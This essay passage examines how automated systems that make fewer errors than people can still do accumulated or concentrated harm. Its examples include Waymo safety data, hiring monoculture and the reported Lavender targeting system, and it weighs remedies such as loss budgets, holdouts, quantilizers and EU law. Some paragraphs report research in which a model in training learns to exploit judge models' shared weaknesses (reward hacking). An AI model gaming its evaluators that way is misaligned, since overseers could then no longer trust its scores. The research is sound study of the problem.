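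The crash comparisons also exclude freeways. In late 2026, California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways, calling them an immediate danger to public safety. According to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, cars near San Francisco had entered roadworks and tried to get around a police roadblock. Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. A good record on city streets does little to show whether the state was right.

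### Which drivers to compare the system with

Waymo's human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, which makes the average driver easier to beat than a good one. Suppose human drivers cause four injury crashes per million miles, and such drivers cover a tenth of the miles but cause half the crashes. The other drivers cause about 2.2 per million miles. A system that causes three is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a typical sober, attentive one.

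Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the higher standard. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences, so passing a school bus illegally could count against a vehicle even if nobody was hurt.

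Waymo would probably meet the safety standard on city streets. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. To do as well, careful drivers would have to be involved in fewer than 18% of all human injury crashes (0.67 ÷ 3.77). That is hard to believe, because careless drivers also hit careful ones. Nobody can check this directly, because no one knows how many miles careful people drive.

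Newer human-driven cars are another, stricter comparison because they have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the latest models.

The comparison with car drivers doesn't apply, though, to passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus. Streetsblog SF also cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. But with an injury-crash rate 82% lower per mile, a Waymo ride would still involve 64% fewer injury crashes than the car journey it replaced, even if it needed twice as many miles.

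### Who gets hurt and who benefits

A system that reduces the total number of crashes could still increase the risk for some people. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a child who ran out from between cars near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. A human driver might have missed her, or hit her harder. Even if the system prevents nine crashes for each one it causes, the people in the crashes it causes are worse off than if humans had kept driving.

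Waymo can give her family a better answer than the total. Its cars are much less dangerous to pedestrians as a group than human drivers are, so the change was probably in the child's interest beforehand. This is the ex ante justification from the previous section, which Robodebt could not offer, and it applies even if she never rides in a Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) supports this justification, since none of the 11 crash types it examined was significantly more common with Waymo. But neither the pedestrian figures nor the crash types separate out children, and the school-bus incidents are a reason to check the risk to children separately.

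### Whether the comparison survives later updates

A crash record is evidence about the software that was running when the record was collected. Waymo's school-bus recall covered software versions from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. This suggests that an update introduced the fault despite the company's good record until then.

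A system that makes far fewer errors than people can also get much worse and still make fewer than they do. Suppose a company makes its cars cheaper to run through a series of launches, each of which raises the injury crash rate by 5%. If the rate started at Waymo's 0.67 per million miles, it would be about 3.70 after 35 launches, still just below the human benchmark. Detecting the first increase with 80% power would take more than nine billion miles on each version, and detecting the last would still take about 1.8 billion.

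There is no public evidence that Waymo is trading safety for cost like this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early study that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles the figure is 82%, so the advantage has lasted through years of updates. But the 82% is cumulative, so a recent decline would be slow to show up in it.

Once the cars are on the road, an update should be judged against the current version rather than against human drivers, because the choice is between those two versions. If a cheap precaution would prevent half of the remaining injuries, the fact that people would have caused more doesn't justify leaving it out. Waymo says that its crash comparisons don't establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses a separate process to decide whether each release is safe enough.

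### When every employer makes the same mistake

An error count also leaves out how the errors are distributed. Suppose qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, an applicant's chance of ten wrongful rejections is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all the employers use the same system and it gives the same answer each time for a given applicant, the chance is one in ten.

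The employers make 1,000 wrongful rejections in both cases. With independent errors, about 350 applicants get no wrongful rejections, and hardly anyone gets more than four. With the shared system, 900 get none and the other 100 are wrongly rejected by every employer. Cutting the shared system's error rate to 5% would still leave one applicant in 20 unable to get any of the jobs. Total harm isn't proportional to the number of errors here, because a tenth rejection can do far more damage than the first.

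Real recruiters don't make independent errors, though. Suppose a tenth of applicants have unusual CVs, and every recruiter has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting each of them but wrongly rejects few enough of the others to keep the average at 10%. About one applicant in 10,000 will then be wrongly rejected by every recruiter. That is a million times the rate for independent errors, but a thousandth of the rate for the shared system.

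Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one system *algorithmic monoculture*. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they showed that employers who share an accurate algorithm can hire weaker staff than if each had used its own less accurate method. Each employer may still do better by switching to the accurate algorithm, given what the others are using. When two employers share a ranking, the second to hire is subject to the same mistakes as the first, while a separate assessment would give overlooked candidates another chance.

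In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring *outcome homogenisation* by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. In the example of the ten employers, sharing a system makes it a billion times as common for all ten to fail the same person as it would be by chance. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites their results as evidence that systems with shared components tend to exclude the same people.

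The newest measurement, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers 3 million real job applicants whom one company's algorithms had screened for many employers. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten. The important finding is that this rate was higher than chance would predict, since independent decisions would also produce 4% if each position rejected about 72% of applicants. The study doesn't establish that the rejections were wrong, or that human recruiters would have spread them more evenly.

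Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the objection. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes systematic exclusion more likely and conclude that the common objections to it fail. One reason for doubt is that employers have a fixed number of jobs. If they all reject one good candidate, they hire somebody else, so the number of people without work needn't rise.

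*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) concludes that more similar rankings make the overall result more efficient, though they can widen inequality if the rankings agree more about one group than another. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to total welfare in the hiring market it models.

These are good reasons not to assume that monoculture harms a job market as a whole. They are less reassuring for someone whom every employer turns away. They also don't carry over to identity checks or benefit claims, because when every agency wrongly refuses the same person, nobody else gets a place as a result.

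### The Lavender reports

The defence is hardest to accept when the people harmed get nothing from the system. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's army was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets for assassination in Gaza. Fortune (2024) summarised the report the next day. The original report relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, which outsiders cannot fully check.

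John reports in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza* that, according to the officers, the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. ScheerPost's *IDF Allowed 100 Civilian Deaths for Every Hamas Official* (2024) adds that Lavender marked 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Its headline gives the alleged limit on civilian deaths. One officer blamed most of the mistakes on phones that suspects had given to a relative or a stranger.

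The army denied that it let software choose targets and said that people made the decisions. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers could attack (Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024)). The officers claimed that a human check could take as little as 20 seconds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

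If the alleged figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army may not have attacked all of them. There is no published figure for how often analysts would have been wrong without it. Even with a lower error rate than analysts, Lavender could have made more errors if it let the army mark far more people. For example, if analysts working by hand had marked 1,000 people and got 20% of them wrong, they would have made only 200 mistakes, at twice Lavender's alleged error rate.

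The error rate also leaves out civilians who die in an attack on a correctly identified militant. A casualty limit permits these deaths up to a set number, so a perfectly accurate system could still kill many civilians.

A man the system wrongly marks, and the family in his house, bear these risks for somebody else's military advantage. The best reply is that an army attacking with worse information would put them in even more danger. But the system benefits them only if the army would otherwise have carried out similar attacks. If Lavender instead made thousands of additional attacks possible, it increased the danger to the people it misidentified.

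## Ways to limit accumulated harm, and what they cost

Operators can limit accumulated harm by tracking the total loss from all their launches, or by optimising less aggressively. Governments can also require them to assess and reduce the risks of the whole system. Making fewer errors than people does not protect against accumulated harm, because a system can do so while getting steadily worse.

### A yearly budget for losses

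In the earlier example, fifty launches each lowered a metric by 0.1%, and all of them passed because the guardrail applied to each launch separately. A *cumulative budget* limits the total loss from all launches in a year. With a budget of 0.5%, the company could make five such launches, for a total loss of 0.499% (1 − 0.999^5). A sixth would bring the total to about 0.6%, so the company would have to stop at five, with the metric at 99.5% of its original level instead of the 95.1% it would reach after all fifty.

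The company has to know when it has used up the budget, and it can't work this out by adding up the results of separate tests. Each test in the example had a standard error of 0.28%. If the tests use different users, the sum of five results has a standard error of about 0.63% (0.28% × √5), which is larger than the whole budget. A permanent holdout avoids this problem because it measures all the launches in one comparison. A holdout of about 1.25 million people, compared with tens of millions of ordinary users, is enough to detect a 0.5% loss with 80% power.

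Even then, the company must decide what to do when the result is unclear. If it stops launching only when the measured loss exceeds 0.5%, it will miss a true loss of that size half the time. Launching only while the data rule out a 0.5% loss protects users better, but even if its launches have done no harm, the company will have to stop in about one year in five.

Smaller operators can use holdouts too if they measure the right thing. Suppose the travel insurer had kept the explanation box on a random 5% of claims for a year (150,000 claims) and counted how many claimants gave up. If removing the box raised the share who gave up from 1% to 1.1%, the difference would be nearly four standard errors. In the original two-week test, the same difference would have been less than one standard error.

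Some losses appear only after the budget year has ended. Extra ads on Pandora took more than a year to have their full effect, so a company would need to keep each holdout for perhaps two years and start a new one every year. Its engineers would have to maintain several versions of the product. Sigerson and colleagues point out that an algorithm that learns from all users' behaviour may carry some of the new version's effects into the holdout, but separating the data can itself create differences between the groups.

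People in the holdout also miss any improvements. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, and a year's launches make it 2% more valuable to each of them. Keeping 1.25 million people on the old version then loses as much value as taking the product away from 25,000 people for a year. If the launches instead cause a hidden loss of 4.9%, reversing them restores as much value as giving the product back to 4.9 million people. Ignoring engineering costs, the holdout is worth keeping if the chance of such a loss is above about 0.5%.

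That calculation is a poor guide when the launches protect people from serious harm. Facebook's integrity holdout left some users with weaker filters against clickbait for two years, which is acceptable for the sake of useful evidence, but it would not be acceptable to leave them without a fix for a security flaw. A company should give such fixes to everyone, even though the holdout then can't measure their effects.

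A holdout can run alongside short tests, so the company keeps the speed that Netflix's researchers value, but the budget slows it down. If each of the 45 cancelled launches would have raised the main metric by 0.2%, the company gives up a gain of about 9.4%. Like Meta's revenue cap, a fixed budget doesn't account for how much each change is worth. When the budget runs out, it is therefore better for senior managers to review the launches than to ban them automatically.

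Budgets can also become targets. A team that has used only 0.2% of its allowance by November may treat the other 0.3% as permission to launch changes it would otherwise have dropped. Or it may shift the damage to something the budget doesn't cover. Requiring every launch to justify its own loss would help with the first problem, but shifting the damage is another case of Goodhart's law, and a stricter budget may make it worse.

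### Stopping before the goal gets worse

Overoptimisation does harm only after the goal has peaked, so an obvious remedy is to stop before then. But the peak is hard to find without measuring the goal.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the metric could be. They describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The metric and the goal are then two directions in the space of possible behaviours, separated by an angle of at most θ. At first, a system can move straight in the metric's direction, which also advances the goal if θ is below 90°. Later it runs into limits on what it can do and has to turn. If it is now moving at an angle φ to the metric's direction, it could be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ to the goal's. The goal may be getting worse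 once that total exceeds 90°, or in other words when

cos φ < sin θ

The left side is how fast the metric improves per unit of change in behaviour, as a share of the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30°, training should stop when that share falls below 50%. If θ is 10°, it can continue until the share falls to about 17%.

If θ is correct, the rule stops training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in simulated environments, such as small grids that a program had to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the other four-fifths of the experiments there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward.

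The rule therefore makes most sense where overoptimisation would be disastrous. It also depends heavily on the estimate of θ. An overestimate stops the system sooner than necessary, while an underestimate may leave it with no protection. Estimating θ well usually requires some direct evidence about the goal, such as expert judgements.

A developer with that kind of evidence can also monitor it during training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a training run when its score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row. In the paper's simulations, this stopped 99% of overoptimising runs and only 1.5% of healthy ones. A rule that stopped every run at a fixed point also halted 64.5% of the healthy runs.

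Those results are probably too optimistic, because the researchers generated the training curves themselves and the evaluation measured true quality with little noise. If a noisy score fluctuates around a constant value, three readings in a row will be in falling order one time in six. Waiting for more falls reduces false alarms, but in the simulations a rule that required four consecutive falls hardly ever stopped anything.

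There is some evidence from real training that stopping early can help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training when a detector found signs of overoptimisation substantially improved a small language model's answers, and worked better than a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model. But GPT-4 judged the answers, so the test could have missed any faults that GPT-4 shares.

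### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit optimisation pressure. Her *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks these actions by a metric and picks one at random from the top 10%, or some other share q, instead of taking the best.

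Suppose a company's engineers could propose any of 10,000 designs with equal probability, and the design with the highest score would cause $1 million of hidden harm. Picking a design at random has an expected harm of $100. A company that always picks the highest-scoring design causes the full $1 million. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1,000 designs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the harmful one, so its expected harm is $1,000.

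A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top tenth of actions has at most ten times the expected harm of an ordinary choice from the base distribution. This is because restricting the choice to the top tenth makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the general guarantee that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, where q is the fraction it chooses from.

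The guarantee is useful only if ordinary actions are fairly safe, and it gets weaker over a series of choices. If the harms of 200 choices add up, the total is at most ten times that of 200 ordinary choices. But if the harm comes from a particular combination, as OpenAI suspected with the GPT-4o update, the limit grows tenfold with each choice, so three choices could be 1,000 times as harmful as three ordinary ones.

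Random choice also loses some of the benefit of optimising when the metric is reasonably good. If the metric's errors are independent of the goal and both follow normal distributions, picking at random from the top ten of 100 designs gives only about 69% of the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed metrics. In one, the metric rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the program that maximised it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse in the other two, where imitation would also have been easier.

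Khalaf and colleagues studied a newer version of best-of-n that favours higher-scoring answers without always choosing the highest. The chance of choosing an answer is proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one experiment, the metric agreed with the true reward except among the top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant worse answers. With the best value of λ, the method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 answers to choose from.

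To find that value, the developer needs true scores for a sample of answers. This is practical when the developer has an expensive evaluation and the budget to run it once. It is much harder for a goal such as users' well-being over several years.

### Combining several metrics

If metrics have different faults, averaging them should cancel some of the errors. Suppose each metric's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared with the other metrics and half independent. Averaging four metrics reduces the variance to 0.625 (0.5 + 0.5/4), but adding more metrics can't reduce it below the shared 0.5.

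*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for averaging reward models. If the average is close enough to the true reward on the original model's answers, optimising the average also improves the true reward. In experiments, averaging helps more when the models make different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models resisted overoptimisation better than single ones, especially when the models had gone through separate initial training. Some faults remained because every model in the group had them.

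*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a harder test where four small language models from different developers judged each answer. The model in training still learned to exploit their average verdict, using strategies that worked on all four. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise cautions that the correlations between judges' errors don't fully describe what happens when a system searches for the judges' weaknesses. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave combining metrics to future work, so their theorems offer no guarantee for it.

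Combining metrics is more promising when one of them is close to the goal but too noisy for small tests. Chou gives a formula that shifts weight from the proxy to the main business metric as the test gets larger. With the settings from one of his simulations, the main metric gets about 7% of the weight with 1,000 users in each group and 89% with 20,000. By the same reasoning, a company should judge a large holdout mainly by the outcome it cares about, even if it has to judge each launch by a proxy.

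### Duties under European law

An operator may have little reason to use any of these methods if the harm falls on other people. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes legal duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, including risks to public health, children and users' mental well-being, at least once a year and before releasing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

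The yearly assessment is well suited to addressing accumulated harm because it covers the combined effect of launches too small to need their own assessment. But the Act sets no numerical limit on risk and doesn't require platforms to keep holdouts, so a platform could formally meet the duty without measuring the total harm.

Regulators have acted fastest against single features. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. A broader investigation of TikTok, opened in February 2024, took two years to reach a preliminary finding that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications together made the app addictive. TikTok rejects that finding.

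The Commission's preliminary finding on Meta's scam ads also concerns a risk that persisted from one assessment to the next. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers, not for failing to reduce systemic risk.

The EU's AI Act has a more explicit test for high-risk systems, which include those that decide who receives public benefits. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. A system with fifty hazards could therefore fail because of its overall risk, even if the risk from each hazard is acceptable. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after release, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems.

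The Act sets no numerical threshold for what is acceptable and leaves the first judgement to the provider. Its definition of AI also leaves gaps. It would probably have covered the Dutch childcare-benefit model, which learned from past applications, but probably not Robodebt's averaging, because the Act is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people.

Nobody can yet judge how well these duties work. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

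### Audits and access to holdout data

Outsiders need a platform's data to check whether its risks are falling. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, include A/B test results as an example of such data.

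An auditor whom the platform chooses and pays may be reluctant to lose a client. Access for researchers is a useful check on this and would let someone without ties to Meta repeat the study of Facebook's ad-free users. Holdout data would reveal more about accumulated harm than a list of individual changes, such as the one a US court ordered Google to provide for its ad auctions.

Giving outside researchers access also creates problems. Detailed records can expose users' private behaviour, so researchers may have to work inside the company's secure systems. A company that expects outsiders to see bad results may also decide not to run the holdout, so that there are no data to request. A law could prevent this by requiring the largest platforms to keep a holdout and to register in advance which launches the holdout excludes and what they will measure.
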